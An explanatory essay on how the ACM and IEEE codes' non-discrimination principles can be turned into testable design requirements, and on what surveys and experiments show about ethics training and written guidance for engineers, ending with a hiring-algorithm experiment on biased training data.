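# Turning non-discrimination into engineering requirements, and what ethics training contributes

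## Values, requirements and bias: the basic ideas

Professional societies for engineers and programmers forbid discrimination in their codes of ethics. In principle 1.4 of the code it adopted in June 2018, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international computing society, tells computing professionals to "be fair and take action not to discriminate" (ACM, 2018). The guidance under the principle lists thirteen characteristics, including age, disability, race, sex and labour union membership, and ends with "any other inappropriate factor". ACM also applies the rule to what professionals build. It says that technologies should be as inclusive and accessible as possible, and that failing to design for this may count as unfair discrimination.

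That clause leaves most design decisions to the engineer. Suppose a team is writing software that turns doctors' dictation into written notes. The team first has to choose which groups to compare. Thirteen characteristics and an open-ended remainder give more groups than any team can test, and combinations such as older women with a regional accent add many more. The team also has to decide which differences matter, such as the share of words the software gets wrong, the time doctors spend on corrections, or how many doctors give up and type. If the software gets 6% of women's words wrong and 5% of men's, the clause does not settle whether a gap of that size is discrimination. The figures also depend on how the team measured them, since recordings of people reading aloud in a quiet office might show no gap where recordings from a busy ward would show a large one.

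Members of IEEE, the corresponding society for electrical and electronics engineers, agree to treat all persons fairly and with respect and not to discriminate on grounds such as race, gender or disability. This promise concerns conduct towards people, so an engineer could arguably keep it with every colleague and client and still ship dictation software that works badly for women. The matching clause in IEEE's *Code of Ethics* (1990) named six characteristics. The later text adds sexual orientation, gender identity and gender expression, but neither version of the clause mentions products.

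ACM deliberately left gaps in its code. The task force that revised the code reported in Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, that it had received numerous requests for clear definitions of terms such as "harm" and "public good". It declined, partly because social values change and partly because the code already asks professionals to maintain their skill in ethical reflection. It also declined to add separate principles on artificial intelligence and cyber security, on the grounds that professionals can derive the right behaviour from the general ones. The first draft of principle 1.4 told professionals not to "discriminate unfairly", because discrimination need not be unfair (a spam filter, for example, discriminates between messages). Critics saw a loophole for anyone willing to call their own discrimination fair, and the task force returned to the 1992 wording.

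These are reasonable choices for a text that has to serve students, managers and programmers in every branch of computing. But they mean that someone else, usually the product's design team, has to derive the requirements.

### From a value to a requirement

ACM names equality, tolerance, respect for others and justice as the values behind principle 1.4. A value is something people hold to be worth protecting or promoting, stated without any instruction about what to do. Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, define values as what is important to people in their lives, with an emphasis on ethics. The philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel accepts this as a working definition, but cautions in *Design for values* (2024) that some people find it important to treat others differently because of their gender or race, and that this does not make discrimination morally valuable.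 A team that asks its users what they care about therefore still has to judge which answers it has reason to follow.

Values are too general to steer a design directly, because the same value can lead to different designs depending on how designers understand it. Van de Poel gives the example of privacy in a health app. Designers who understand privacy as secrecy will collect as little data as they can and delete it after a while. Designers who understand it as control over one's own information will build screens on which users choose what to share, and a database that records their choices.

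Van de Poel places two further levels below the value. A norm is a rule or goal that expresses what respecting the value requires in a kind of situation. A design requirement is a statement about a particular product that a test can show to be true or false. He uses the term "specification" for the step-by-step move from values to norms to requirements, and draws the result as a diagram called the values hierarchy.

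Engineers have long done this for safety, usually without using these terms. The textbook chapter *Designing for Values* gives the example of a bridge. The value is safety, and the norm, which the chapter calls a "design principle", is that the bridge should hold five times its expected load. A footbridge with an expected load of 40 tonnes must therefore hold 200 tonnes, a requirement that an engineer can check the drawings against.

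Equality allows the same treatment. For the dictation software, a vague requirement and a testable one might read as follows:

- The software shall work equally well for women and men.
- On ward recordings of 500 women and 500 men dictating the same notes, the percentage of words the software gets wrong shall differ between the two groups by no more than one point.

A tester cannot fail a product against the first sentence, because two people can run different tests, get different answers and both claim to have checked it. The second sentence has several faults. It leaves out accents, someone has to justify the one-point figure, and software that is equally bad for everybody would satisfy it unless a further requirement caps the error rate. But a colleague can see these faults in the text and object to them before the software reaches a hospital.

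A product can also meet a testable requirement and still fail the people the requirement was meant to help. In the introduction to the code, ACM describes a book-reading app that meets its requirement to enlarge the text for people with poor sight, but the instructions for doing so appear in a tiny font. The requirement did not cover how users would learn to enlarge the text.

Writing a requirement also does not guarantee that a company will act on it. Horton's *Case Study*, a fictional case that ACM publishes to show how its code applies, describes a company whose web tool hides its edit button until the mouse pointer passes over the item. The company has a diversity advisory board and requires every product to conform to the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a public standard that includes a criterion on keyboard operation. Testers find that the tab, enter and arrow keys cannot reach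 the button, so blind people and others who cannot point and click cannot use the edit function. The company's leaders, who want to keep to the launch date, question how many blind people use the product and release it anyway. Support costs then rise and some customers go back to the old version. The invented case is not evidence of how companies behave, but it shows that establishing a failure is a separate job from deciding whether to act on it. The written criterion let the testers establish the failure beyond dispute, but the decision to act was up to the company's leaders.

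### Who is affected, and what counts as bias

The requirement for the dictation software compares doctors because they speak into it. They are its direct stakeholders, the people who use the product. Patients are indirect stakeholders, people whom a product affects even though they don't use it. A wrong dose in the notes harms the patient, not the doctor who dictated it. "Indirect" describes how the effect reaches people, not its size, as *Designing for Values* points out with the example of people who live near a power plant. The ACM even calls all people stakeholders in computing. This is hard to fault as a moral claim, but it doesn't help a team decide whom to recruit for a test.

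In its loosest sense, "bias" means any slant. In *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems*, a report on a workshop at a 1995 conference on human-computer interaction, Friedman, Brok and colleagues (1996) define it more narrowly. They call a computer system biased if it systematically discriminates against certain people and does so unfairly, by denying them something good or imposing something bad on unreasonable grounds. Dictation software that drops every tenth word for every speaker makes a systematic error but is not biased against anyone. Losing one woman's recording by chance would not be bias either, because that error is not systematic.

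The second condition depends on norms, because no measurement can show by itself that grounds are unreasonable. Two engineers may agree that the software gets 6% of women's words wrong and 5% of men's, and still disagree about whether it is biased, because one thinks any avoidable gap is unfair and the other thinks a gap is unfair only if it affects patients. A usable definition of bias therefore has to include a norm. Bias is a systematic difference in how a product treats or serves groups of people that counts as unfair under a stated norm. A team that has not stated the norm can report a difference, but it has no agreed basis for deciding whether the difference is bias.

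### Three sources of bias

In "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996), computer scientist Batya Friedman and philosopher Helen Nissenbaum sorted biases by origin into three categories that researchers still use.

Pre-existing bias comes from society, an organisation or the designers' own attitudes, and exists before the product does. People can build it in deliberately, but it mostly enters unnoticed. Huff and Cooper (1987), in *Sex Bias in Educational Software*, asked 43 educators with programming experience to design software for boys, for girls or simply for "students". The programs for girls were learning tools, while those for boys and for "students" resembled games, so the designers with the neutral brief had apparently pictured a boy. The study was small, is almost forty years old and involved educators, not professional engineers, but it illustrates a kind of bias that a code of ethics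 has difficulty preventing. Nobody had asked these designers to favour boys, and a clause against discrimination would have helped only if it had led them to ask whom they were imagining.

Technical bias arises while designers solve technical problems. Its causes include hardware limits, the reuse of an algorithm outside the setting it was written for, and the conversion of human matters into numbers or categories. One example in the workshop report is punch-card voting systems in the United States. Their physical interface was so awkward that it needed long written instructions. Voters with little schooling were more likely to misunderstand these and spoil their ballots by leaving a contest blank or choosing two candidates for one post. This could happen even if the designers had no prejudice against these voters.

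Emergent bias appears only once people use the product, often long after the design is finished. Knowledge or cultural values may have changed since then, or the users may differ from the ones the designers had in mind. Friedman and her co-authors give the example of American educational software that wraps lessons in games and rewards competitive, individual play. It puts pupils from a culture that prizes cooperation at a disadvantage, although it may have served its first users well.

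Each source of bias needs attention at a different time. A team can look for pre-existing bias in its brief, assumptions and data before it builds anything, and for technical bias in a prototype. Emergent bias will not show up in tests that the team runs before release on the users it expected. Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020), in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, report a concern that research on fairness in machine learning (software that finds its rules in data) had concentrated on pre-existing bias and neglected the other two sources. If the concern is right, even a strictly worded requirement will leave those two unexamined if it covers only the data a system learns from.

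### Why values belong in the design stage

Friedman's work on bias was part of a larger programme called value sensitive design, a family of methods for bringing human values into design from the start. She and the psychologist Peter Kahn laid the groundwork in a 1992 paper on human agency and responsible system design, and she first used the term "value sensitive design" in a 1996 article. In 1999 she and Kahn joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington, where the three set up a laboratory for value sensitive design. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning describe the aim as accounting for human values throughout the design process, and count freedom from bias among those values.

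Friedman and Hendry argue that ignoring values during design is not a responsible option, because every technology to some degree reflects human values and affects them in turn. They reject the common view that tools are neutral and values come in only with use, which would make the user's conduct the place to prevent discrimination. The punch-card voting machines are an example in their favor. By election day, voters could do little about an interface designed long before, and even a scrupulously fair election official could only give them better directions. The argument is more limited for emergent bias, which results from a change in users or circumstances that the designers may have had no way to foresee. Products therefore still need checks once they are in use, even if their designers considered values early.

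Participants in the 1995 workshop wanted designers and managers to learn about bias, and thought the need for this too obvious to require much argument. They also wanted better standards, with freedom from bias joining reliability, accuracy and efficiency among the criteria for judging a system and having a place in requirements gathering, project planning and testing. They did not test how well either measure would work without the other. This left open whether engineers who have had ethics training notice bias when nothing in the task points to it, and what an explicit requirement adds, both for engineers who would have noticed and for those who would not. Researchers have since studied a version of the first question with developers who had just read ACM's code.

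## What ethics courses change in engineers

Reading a code of ethics takes a few minutes, but a university course can give students weeks of practice in thinking about whom a product might harm. Researchers have surveyed students before and after these courses and asked working engineers what they remember of them. The findings depend heavily on what the researchers measured.

Ethics training could have made an engineer who joins the dictation software team more interested in whether the software serves women and men equally well, or more confident that she can raise the matter with her manager. It could also have taught her to spot bias in a design she is given, for example by noticing that nearly all the recordings come from men, and to write a testable requirement that rules bias out. A questionnaire can record interest and confidence, but someone has to set her a task and mark the result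 to find out whether she can spot bias or write the requirement. Researchers who study ethics courses have hardly ever done so.

### What degree programmes have to teach

ABET, which accredits engineering degrees in the United States, makes ethics one of seven outcomes that students must reach by graduation. The 2018 wording, quoted in *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students* (Howland, Jesiek and colleagues, 2024), requires "an ability to recognize ethical and professional responsibilities in engineering situations" and judgments that consider global, economic, environmental and societal effects. It does not mention bias, equality or discrimination, and in 2025 ABET removed references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its criteria. A programme could therefore meet the ethics outcome with lessons on bridge collapses and conflicts of interest,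 without covering whether products work equally well for different groups.

Computing departments have separate curriculum guidelines, CS2023, from ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. According to *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), their aim for ethics teaching is that students understand how society and computing influence each other, and their own role in this. A student could achieve this without ever testing a system for bias.

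Many students get little ethics teaching. Abdalla and colleagues cite earlier work that found required ethics courses at only 33% of the universities surveyed. Cech and Finelli (2024), in *Learning to prioritize the public good*, surveyed a representative sample of practising US engineers, and nearly a third said they had never had training in their responsibilities to the public. The newest graduates may be no better off. *Left on their Own* reports interviews with 62 master's students in electrical and computer engineering at one large public university. Most felt unprepared for the ethical problems that artificial intelligence would bring to their work. Students also said their courses often left ethics out or treated it as a "soft skill".

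### Concern for the public over a whole degree

An ethics course is a small part of an engineering degree, and the rest of the degree may work against it. The sociologist Erin Cech makes this argument in *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), a study that followed 326 engineering students at four Massachusetts colleges. The students became less concerned about professional and ethical responsibilities, the consequences of technology and how people use machines. Their average score for "social consciousness" also fell, from 2.94 in the first year to 2.74 in the fourth on a four-point scale. The score averages how important students found improving society, being active in their community, promoting racial understanding and helping people in need.

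Cech uses "culture of disengagement" to mean that students learn to see public welfare as marginal to being an engineer. Students thought their programmes put much more weight on mathematics, science and innovation than on ethics or policy. Two of the four colleges had set out to teach engineering differently, but according to *Culture of Disengagement* their students' beliefs differed little from those of students at the traditional colleges. Concern for the public also did not recover among graduates who took engineering jobs.

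*Trained to Disengage?* (Cech, 2010), an earlier version of the study, breaks the decline down by question for 245 students from the same project, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Smith College and Olin College. The importance students placed on promoting racial understanding fell from 2.59 to 2.20, the largest drop of the four items and about twice the drop in the average. This item is the closest to racial equity, though a student could lose interest in promoting racial understanding in her own life and still test her software on speakers of every race.

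Cech also argued that the programmes caused the decline. Students who thought their programme stressed ethics, policy and a broad education lost less of their social consciousness than other students. This is suggestive, but students who already care about public welfare may be more likely to notice when a lecturer mentions it. The 2010 analysis also covered only people who stayed in engineering, with no history or biology students for comparison, so part of the decline could come from being four years older.

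Howland and colleagues looked for the same decline a decade later and did not find it. They surveyed students at Arizona State, Brigham Young, Purdue and the Colorado School of Mines between 2015 and 2019, and 226 of the 757 who answered the first survey completed all three rounds. On four questions almost identical to Cech's, the average was 2.97 in the first year and 2.95 in the last. Promoting racial understanding became more important to these students, and the researchers point out that the period included the 2016 presidential election and intense national argument about race. The students were volunteers and most dropped out, although those who left had started with similar scores. The result still shows that concern does not always fall during an engineering degree. It also suggests that events outside the university can change students' views on race as much as their courses can.

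Some of the students' answers fit Cech's account better. In all three rounds, they ranked health and safety as the most important of seven considerations in engineering work, and social considerations as the least important. Their average score on an eight-question test of ethics and professional judgment rose from 5.57 to 5.91 over four years. Howland and colleagues attribute some of that gain to ethics teaching, but they had no comparison group of students who hadn't been taught ethics.

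Howland and colleagues review earlier attempts to test moral reasoning, which gave mixed results. In one study, neither a full-semester ethics course nor a short module produced a significant gain on the Defining Issues Test, a standard measure of how people reason about moral dilemmas. In another, a graduate engineering class improved on a test written for engineers but not on the standard one. These tests have scored answers, but they describe the dilemma to the student, while an engineer reviewing a design has to notice that there is one.

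### Working engineers who remember being trained

Cech and Finelli's survey gives the most encouraging evidence for ethics courses. They asked over 500 employed engineers where, if anywhere, they had learned about their responsibilities to the public. Goldenkoff and Cech report in *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?* that engineers whose degree included formal training were 30% more likely than untrained engineers to say they had noticed an ethical problem at work, and 52% more likely to say they had acted on one. Training in engineering classes made the difference, while training at work, in professional societies or elsewhere in college had comparatively little effect.

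Self-selection could explain part of this. Engineers were not randomly assigned to training, so those who took an ethics class may have already cared and might have noticed just as many problems without it. But engineers also choose whether to take part in a professional society, and training there was not associated with a similar difference, which counts against self-selection as the whole explanation.

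The survey also relies on self-report. An engineer who says she noticed an ethical issue may have faced more issues than a colleague who says he noticed none, remembered them better, or called things "ethical" that he would call technical. Teaching people to apply the word more widely is arguably part of an ethics course's purpose. But the survey doesn't record the issues people missed, so we cannot tell from it what share of all issues a trained engineer notices. "Ethical issue" also covers safety shortcuts and falsified test results, not only bias.

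In a smaller study, *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning*, Cech and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned each of 120 employed engineers one of four ethical dilemmas. Engineers who recalled training from their degree felt better prepared to deal with such issues. They were less likely to dismiss the dilemma as irrelevant to their work, to feel uncomfortable about reporting it, or to expect to lose colleagues' respect if they did. Self-selection is possible here too, because the researchers randomised only the dilemmas, not the training.

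Fear of losing respect matters especially when engineers have concerns about equality. *Training Watchdog Engineers* (ASEE Prism, 2021) describes a pilot survey in which half of the employed engineers agreed that "raising concerns about diversity undermines one's credibility as an engineer". They may have been thinking more of hiring and promotion than of products. Still, an engineer who believes this has a reason to keep quiet when a product works worse for some groups, and she would not have that reason if she found a cracked weld.

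### Short modules inside computing courses

Adding ethics modules to ordinary programming courses reduces self-selection, because students enrol for the programming. At the University of Toronto, the computer scientist Diane Horton and colleagues added two ethics modules to a second programming course in 2021. The modules used COVID-19 contact-tracing software, and students had to argue for an assigned stakeholder, such as a health professional or someone who put privacy first. Students in a different programming course, without the modules, were the comparison group.

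Both groups answered six questions about their interest in ethical issues in technology and their confidence in dealing with them, for a maximum score of 42. *Notes on*, Somerset's account of the Toronto study, reports that scores rose from 28.14 to 32.39 among the 217 students who had the modules and from 27.87 to 28.21 among the 624 who did not. The final gap of about four points is a tenth of the scale, and because the groups started with nearly equal scores, earlier differences in attitude are unlikely to explain it. However, students were not assigned to courses at random, and women made up 38% of the comparison group but 24% of the group with modules. The modules were also about privacy and public health, so the gain is little evidence of a change in attitudes to discrimination.

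In 2023 the Toronto team reported on students who had modules in several courses. According to Abdalla and colleagues' summary of the results, the first module had the same benefit as before, but further modules in the same semester did not raise confidence further. Scores dropped between semesters and recovered when students took another module, so the effect apparently fades and needs renewing. The team concluded more optimistically that a modest number of modules spread over a degree may be enough to sustain students' attitudes.

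In a 2024 study, the team followed students into industrial and research placements to see whether they learned more about ethics on their own, were better at recognising ethical issues at work, and thought the modules had helped them there. The Embedded Ethics Education Initiative, as the Toronto programme is called, says in its *Publications and Presentations* that the results suggest such effects beyond the classroom but need further assessment. Of the Toronto studies, this one comes closest to testing whether students can find a problem that no teacher has pointed out.

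Northeastern University in Boston taught material much closer to bias. In *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, Kopec, Magnani and colleagues describe modules that were based on value sensitive design and took at most two class periods. In the artificial intelligence course, small groups examined automated systems such as face recognition and a tool for screening families, looked for sources of bias and predicted the resulting harm. In the data mining course, students tried to design a fair hiring procedure and compared philosophical accounts of fairness with formal criteria from computer science.

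Kopec and colleagues surveyed students before and after the modules in autumn 2021 and kept 189 matched pairs of answers. They had no comparison group. On a five-point scale, agreement that design involves value-laden choices at many points rose from 3.87 to 4.21. Agreement that every legal design choice is morally permissible fell from 1.80 to 1.61. Agreement that designers should consider the moral implications of each choice rose only from 4.57 to 4.65, but 64% of students had given the highest answer before the module.

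The researchers included one statement that no ethics module should affect, about how sure students had been, before enrolling, that they wanted to study computing. Agreement with it rose from 3.63 to 3.71, the same increase as for the statement about considering moral implications. Once the researchers allowed for this drift, only the changes on value-laden choices and on the law remained statistically significant. Those two changes are probably real, but they concern students' general beliefs about design.

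Students also said that the modules had improved their ability to notice ethical implications, with an average agreement of 4.13 out of 5. They did not agree with every statement, giving an average of only 2.58 to the claim that the modules had made them better programmers. But students may feel better at noticing bias without having improved. The programme could have partly checked this, because students in both courses wrote an analysis of the values at stake in a particular system, and teaching assistants marked it against a rubric. Kopec and colleagues based their findings on the questionnaires, not on those marks.

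### More confidence, and more faith in technical fixes

In *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025) compared people who had taken a computing ethics or professionalism course with people who had not. They recruited about 470 computing students and professionals in the United States through an online survey platform, and 62% had taken such a course. The comparison adjusted for age, gender, ethnicity and whether the person was still a student.

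The largest differences were in agency, the belief that one can act on ethical problems. Course-takers were more confident in their own ability to discuss and uphold ethics (a standardised coefficient of 0.30) and more inclined to believe that workplaces respond when employees raise concerns (0.27). A standardised coefficient expresses a difference relative to how much people vary. Given the spread of scores in the paper, 0.30 is roughly two thirds of a point on the six-point answer scale.

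Courses had much less effect on the attitude closest to equality. Padiyath and colleagues used two statements to measure how much people valued marginalised perspectives: that social justice should be a fundamental consideration in designing any computing system, and that public software requires input from marginalised groups. The coefficient for course-takers was 0.08, or about a fifth of a point, and was not statistically significant. Two statements are a rough measure, so the study could have missed a small effect. In a separate analysis, however, people who valued marginalised perspectives were slightly more likely to have noticed ethical issues at work. Courses may therefore have little effect on one of the attitudes that would help engineers notice bias.

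Course-takers also believed more strongly in technical fixes, with a coefficient of 0.17. Two of the four statements behind this result are directly about bias. One is that large enough datasets can overcome any bias in collection, and the other is that the right techniques can always correct biases in datasets. Both are false as general rules. If a hospital's records leave out people who could not afford to see a doctor, collecting more of the same records will not add those people.

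Padiyath and colleagues suggest that courses may be presenting ethical problems as technical puzzles. This is plausible, but the data do not establish it. People who like technical solutions may choose different courses than others do, and optimistic people might rate both technology and their own influence highly. Some faith in technical solutions is also useful to an engineer who has to turn equality into something measurable, but there is a risk that she stops at a requirement for the training data.

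### The skills that the surveys leave untested

The table lists what each group of researchers measured. The last column shows the closest each group came to testing whether people can spot bias in a given design.

| Study | Interest or concern | Confidence | Nearest to spotting bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cech | Importance of public welfare | Not measured | Not measured |
| Howland and colleagues | Importance of social and ethical matters | Not measured | Multiple-choice test on ethics |
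| Cech and Finelli | Understanding of public responsibilities | Not measured | Recalling an ethical issue at work |
| Cech and colleagues | Whether a dilemma seemed relevant | Feeling prepared, comfort in reporting | Responding to a dilemma already described |
| Embedded Ethics Education Initiative | Interest in ethics and technology | Confidence in dealing with issues | Recognising ethical issues on placements |
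| Kopec and colleagues | Beliefs about design, motivation | Expecting to find help | Rating one's own ability to notice |
| Padiyath and colleagues | Value placed on ethics training and marginalised perspectives | Agency | Recalling an ethical issue at work |

None of these studies gave trained and untrained engineers the same biased design and counted how many in each group found the fault. None asked participants to write a requirement that would rule the fault out, so the table has no column for that. Either test would be fairly cheap to run. A researcher could give both groups the plan for the dictation software, with recordings from 95 men and five women, and ask for a general design review without mentioning ethics. The researcher could then ask for a test that the finished product must pass, and have independent markers judge whether two testers using it would reach the same verdict.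 Randomised experiments with programmers have come closer, but their interventions were much briefer than a course.

Until someone runs such a test, a manager who hires a graduate with good marks in ethics can reasonably expect her to be more willing to discuss bias, but has no comparable evidence that she can find it or write requirements to prevent it.

### Choosing an employer

Many graduates make the first ethical decision of their career when they choose where to apply for a job. Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States who were looking for work or had just finished looking. Almost all came from universities that required ethics teaching, either as a separate course or as modules.

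The survey asked respondents to rank pay, location, work-life balance, workplace culture, professional development and ethical concerns. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns came last, at 5.01. The researchers then compared each person's stated concerns with the companies that person had applied to and, where the two conflicted, gave examples of the company's relevant conduct. Only 55% of respondents with such a conflict said the examples made them less likely to apply. Others said they needed any job they could get, that every large company does such things, or that somebody else would take the post.

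These answers do not show that the teaching failed. Nearly all the respondents had received some, so the study cannot show how untaught students would have ranked ethics, and graduates who need an income may have few employers to choose from. The survey covered military work, exploitative labour, the environment, privacy and mental health, but not products that discriminate. Still, the answers give reason to doubt that engineers who care about equality will avoid companies that neglect it.

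Respondents also underestimated one another's concern. In the survey, 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but only 1% thought their field as a whole was. If engineers also underestimate their colleagues' concern about bias, several people on a team could see a gap between groups and each assume that nobody else would want to discuss it. A written requirement would put the gap on the agenda without anyone having to raise it first.

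## Experiments on whether codes, reminders and advice change engineers' work

Three research teams have tested written guidance on programmers by randomising who received it. One team used ACM's code of ethics, another used a short text on programmers' responsibility for bias, and the third gave reminders and technical advice to engineers who were building a hiring algorithm. Randomising is easy with a page of text but rarely possible with a university ethics course, and it avoids the self-selection that weakens surveys of people who took courses. The first two teams asked programmers what they would do, and only the third examined software the programmers had built.

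### Developers with and without the ACM code

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 11 short dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a brief version of the code with a link to the full text. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

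Seven of the dilemmas came from posts on a question-and-answer site for programmers, about topics such as collecting user data, reporting wrongdoing and being honest with customers. The rest came from an older experiment with business students. The researchers favoured dilemmas on which pilot participants had disagreed, because people don't need a code to make an obvious choice. Participants picked one of two actions or said they were unsure.

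The code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals responded to any of the 11 dilemmas. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars cut emissions only when it detected an inspection. Of the professionals who had seen the code, 21 of 49 said they would write such software, compared with 21 of 56 who had not. Inattention does not seem to explain the result for students, because the researchers tracked their visits to the web page with the code, and leaving out the two who had apparently skipped it did not change the result.

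The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. If half of the developers without the code would choose a given action, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about 19 percentage points for professionals and 25 for students. A code that changed the decision of one developer in ten would therefore probably have gone unnoticed. A good chance of detecting that effect would require nearly 400 people in each group. The largest gap among the professionals was on a dilemma about intellectual property, where 71% of those with the code and 50% of those without it chose the same action. But with 11 dilemmas and two sets of participants, chance alone would produce about one difference that looks significant, and McNamara and colleagues corrected for this.

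The result does count against the idea that reading the code will change most developers' decisions. But the experiment compared the code only with a general statement about ethics, and had no group working for a company that said nothing on the subject. The themes from the programmers' site also did not include discrimination, so the experiment is at best indirect evidence about principle 1.4.

A side finding may be more useful to teachers. The researchers asked students afterwards whether they had recognised any news stories. None of the nineteen who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal had agreed to write the test-evading software, while the other students were significantly more willing. McNamara and colleagues suggest that linking a decision to a notorious case might influence developers more than a code of ethics does. But they did not randomise who knew about the scandal, and students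 who follow such news may be more cautious anyway.

### Telling programmers that bias is their responsibility

Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *'It wasn't me'*, asked directly about bias. In a five-minute online survey, they randomly assigned each of 263 programmers living in the United States to read one of two texts describing a supposed consensus among leading experts on artificial intelligence. In one, the experts agreed that a programmer's role is technical, that specialised teams, companies and governments are responsible for fairness to groups such as women, black people and people with disabilities, and that autonomous systems will eventually bear responsibility themselves. In the other, they agreed that the role is both technical and ethical, and that programmers share the responsibility because machines cannot bear it.

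The programmers then rated nine statements about what they would do, such as "I will take corrective action to prevent further harm to marginalized groups", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating was 5.36 after the text that stressed responsibility and 4.72 after the text that denied it, a moderate difference (standardised effect 0.39).

Almost all of it came from programmers who were more accepting of inequality between groups. The researchers measured this attitude with four statements, including "It is unjust to try to make groups equal", and split the sample at the median score.

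| Attitude to group hierarchy | Intention after text denying responsibility | Intention after text stressing responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| More accepting half | 3.71 | 5.02 |
| Less accepting half | 5.61 | 5.70 |

In statistical terms, the attitude "moderates" the effect of the text, meaning that the size of the effect depends on the attitude. Román Almánzar and colleagues attribute the pattern to motivation. Programmers who want groups to be equal already intend to correct bias, so a text about their duty adds little. Those more comfortable with hierarchy can use the denial of responsibility as a reason to leave things as they are, and they lose that reason when experts say that correcting bias is their job.

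This is plausible, but the grouping is rough. The median was only 2.5 on the seven-point scale, so the "more accepting" half includes people who mostly favoured equality. Participants also answered the questions on hierarchy after reading the text, and the text could have shifted some of them from one half to the other.

Because no group read a neutral text, the experiment cannot show whether stressing responsibility raised people's intentions, denying it lowered them, or both. Either way, managers have a reason not to tell programmers that bias is not their responsibility.

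It is harder to tell whether these intentions would change how programmers work. A programmer who has just read that experts expect her to combat bias can easily agree that she will, particularly when agreeing requires nothing more of her. In the survey, she had no dataset to check for bias and no deadline that competed with fixing it. Someone could sincerely score 7 on every statement and still not know how to make dictation software work as well for women as for men.

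### A hiring algorithm built by 400 engineers

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which about 400 engineers built something. Most were in a machine learning boot camp at a large research university, where the task was a graded, competitive homework assignment. The boot camp participants averaged 1.2 years of work experience, and 31% had already worked as software engineers for a household-name company. Another 60 engineers were machine learning freelancers, who averaged almost four years' experience.

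Each engineer had to write an algorithm that predicted people's mathematical ability from biographical information like that on a job application. The data came from a survey of adult skills by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which includes a standardised numeracy test. Research on real hiring is hampered because employers see only how well the people they hired perform, but here the researchers had a test score for everyone. The engineers applied their algorithms to 20,000 new people, which gave the researchers 8.2 million predictions to check.

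The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. The comparison group received skewed training data. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019), in a plan registered under a similar title, describe this data as a "dataset of convenience" made up of people who fit social stereotypes about who is good at mathematics, and therefore biased against women. Another group received representative data. The remaining two groups received the skewed data with the help shown in the table.

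| Training data | Help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed | None | Comparison group |
| Representative | None | Less bias, and more hours of work |
| Skewed | Reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate, mainly through lower variance |
| Skewed | Reminder and a plain-language technical paper | Less bias where engineers understood the paper, but most did not follow it |

All four groups had to make predictions for the same representative population, as companies often must when they train a product on whatever data they have and then sell it to everybody.

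The researchers checked for bias by comparing predictions with true scores and by including pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender. If an algorithm gives the woman in such a pair a lower score, her gender must be the cause. But these pairs don't reveal bias that comes from factors correlated with gender. For example, an algorithm that doesn't use gender but lowers scores for years out of work will score both candidates in a pair the same, yet it may still underrate women if they have more career breaks than men. Comparing predictions with true scores can reveal this error.

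Biased predictions came mostly from the biased data. Cowgill and colleagues also found that about a third of the benefit of better data came through the engineers' behaviour. Engineers with representative data spent more hours on their algorithms and responded more strongly to incentives, which the researchers had also randomised. The researchers suggest this is because an extra hour of work achieves more when the data are good. The one-third figure comes from a four-page summary of the study, which gives the direction of the other effects but not their size. It therefore does not show whether, for example, the reminder's benefit was large enough to matter to an employer.

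### Why the reminder improved accuracy but not fairness

The reminder was non-technical and only raised the possibility of algorithmic bias. It made the algorithms more accurate, but mainly by reducing the variance of their predictions rather than the bias, which is a separate source of error.

Suppose that a woman's true score is 270, and that two engineers without the reminder build algorithms that predict 240 and 280. The average prediction is 260, which is 10 points too low. This average error is the bias. The two predictions also lie 20 points either side of their average, and the variance is the square of that distance, 400. A common measure of inaccuracy, the mean squared error, combines the two:

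mean squared error = bias² + variance

The errors of 30 and 10 points give a mean squared error of (900 + 100) / 2 = 500, which is the squared bias of 100 plus the variance of 400.

If two engineers who received the reminder predict 250 and 270, their average is still 260, so the bias is unchanged and they underrate the woman by as much as before on average. But the variance falls to 100 and the mean squared error to 200, so their predictions are much more accurate.

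Bias in this statistical sense is any average error, whoever it affects. It becomes the kind of bias that matters for equality if the algorithms underrate women more than men and the difference is unfair under a stated norm. An employer who looked only at overall accuracy would see the improvement after the reminder and might wrongly conclude that the software had become fairer.

The way engineers usually check their work probably explains this, although the experiment did not isolate it. An engineer who has just read a warning may take more care, for instance by testing the algorithm on data she held back. This check catches algorithms that have fitted accidental patterns, and so reduces variance. But the held-back data come from the same skewed sample. If that sample leaves out capable women, an algorithm that underrates women can still pass her test. To catch the problem she would need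 to know who was left out, which she cannot learn from a general reminder.

### Technical advice that most engineers did not follow

The fourth group received the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for skewed samples. One standard method gives more weight to underrepresented people. If women over 50 make up 20% of the population but only 5% of the sample, each one in the sample counts four times. Another generates artificial examples that resemble underrepresented people.

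Engineers who understood the advice reduced bias, but most did not follow it and produced worse algorithms than engineers who had received only the reminder. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had written in their plan that programmers might not understand new techniques, or might ignore them or implement them incorrectly.

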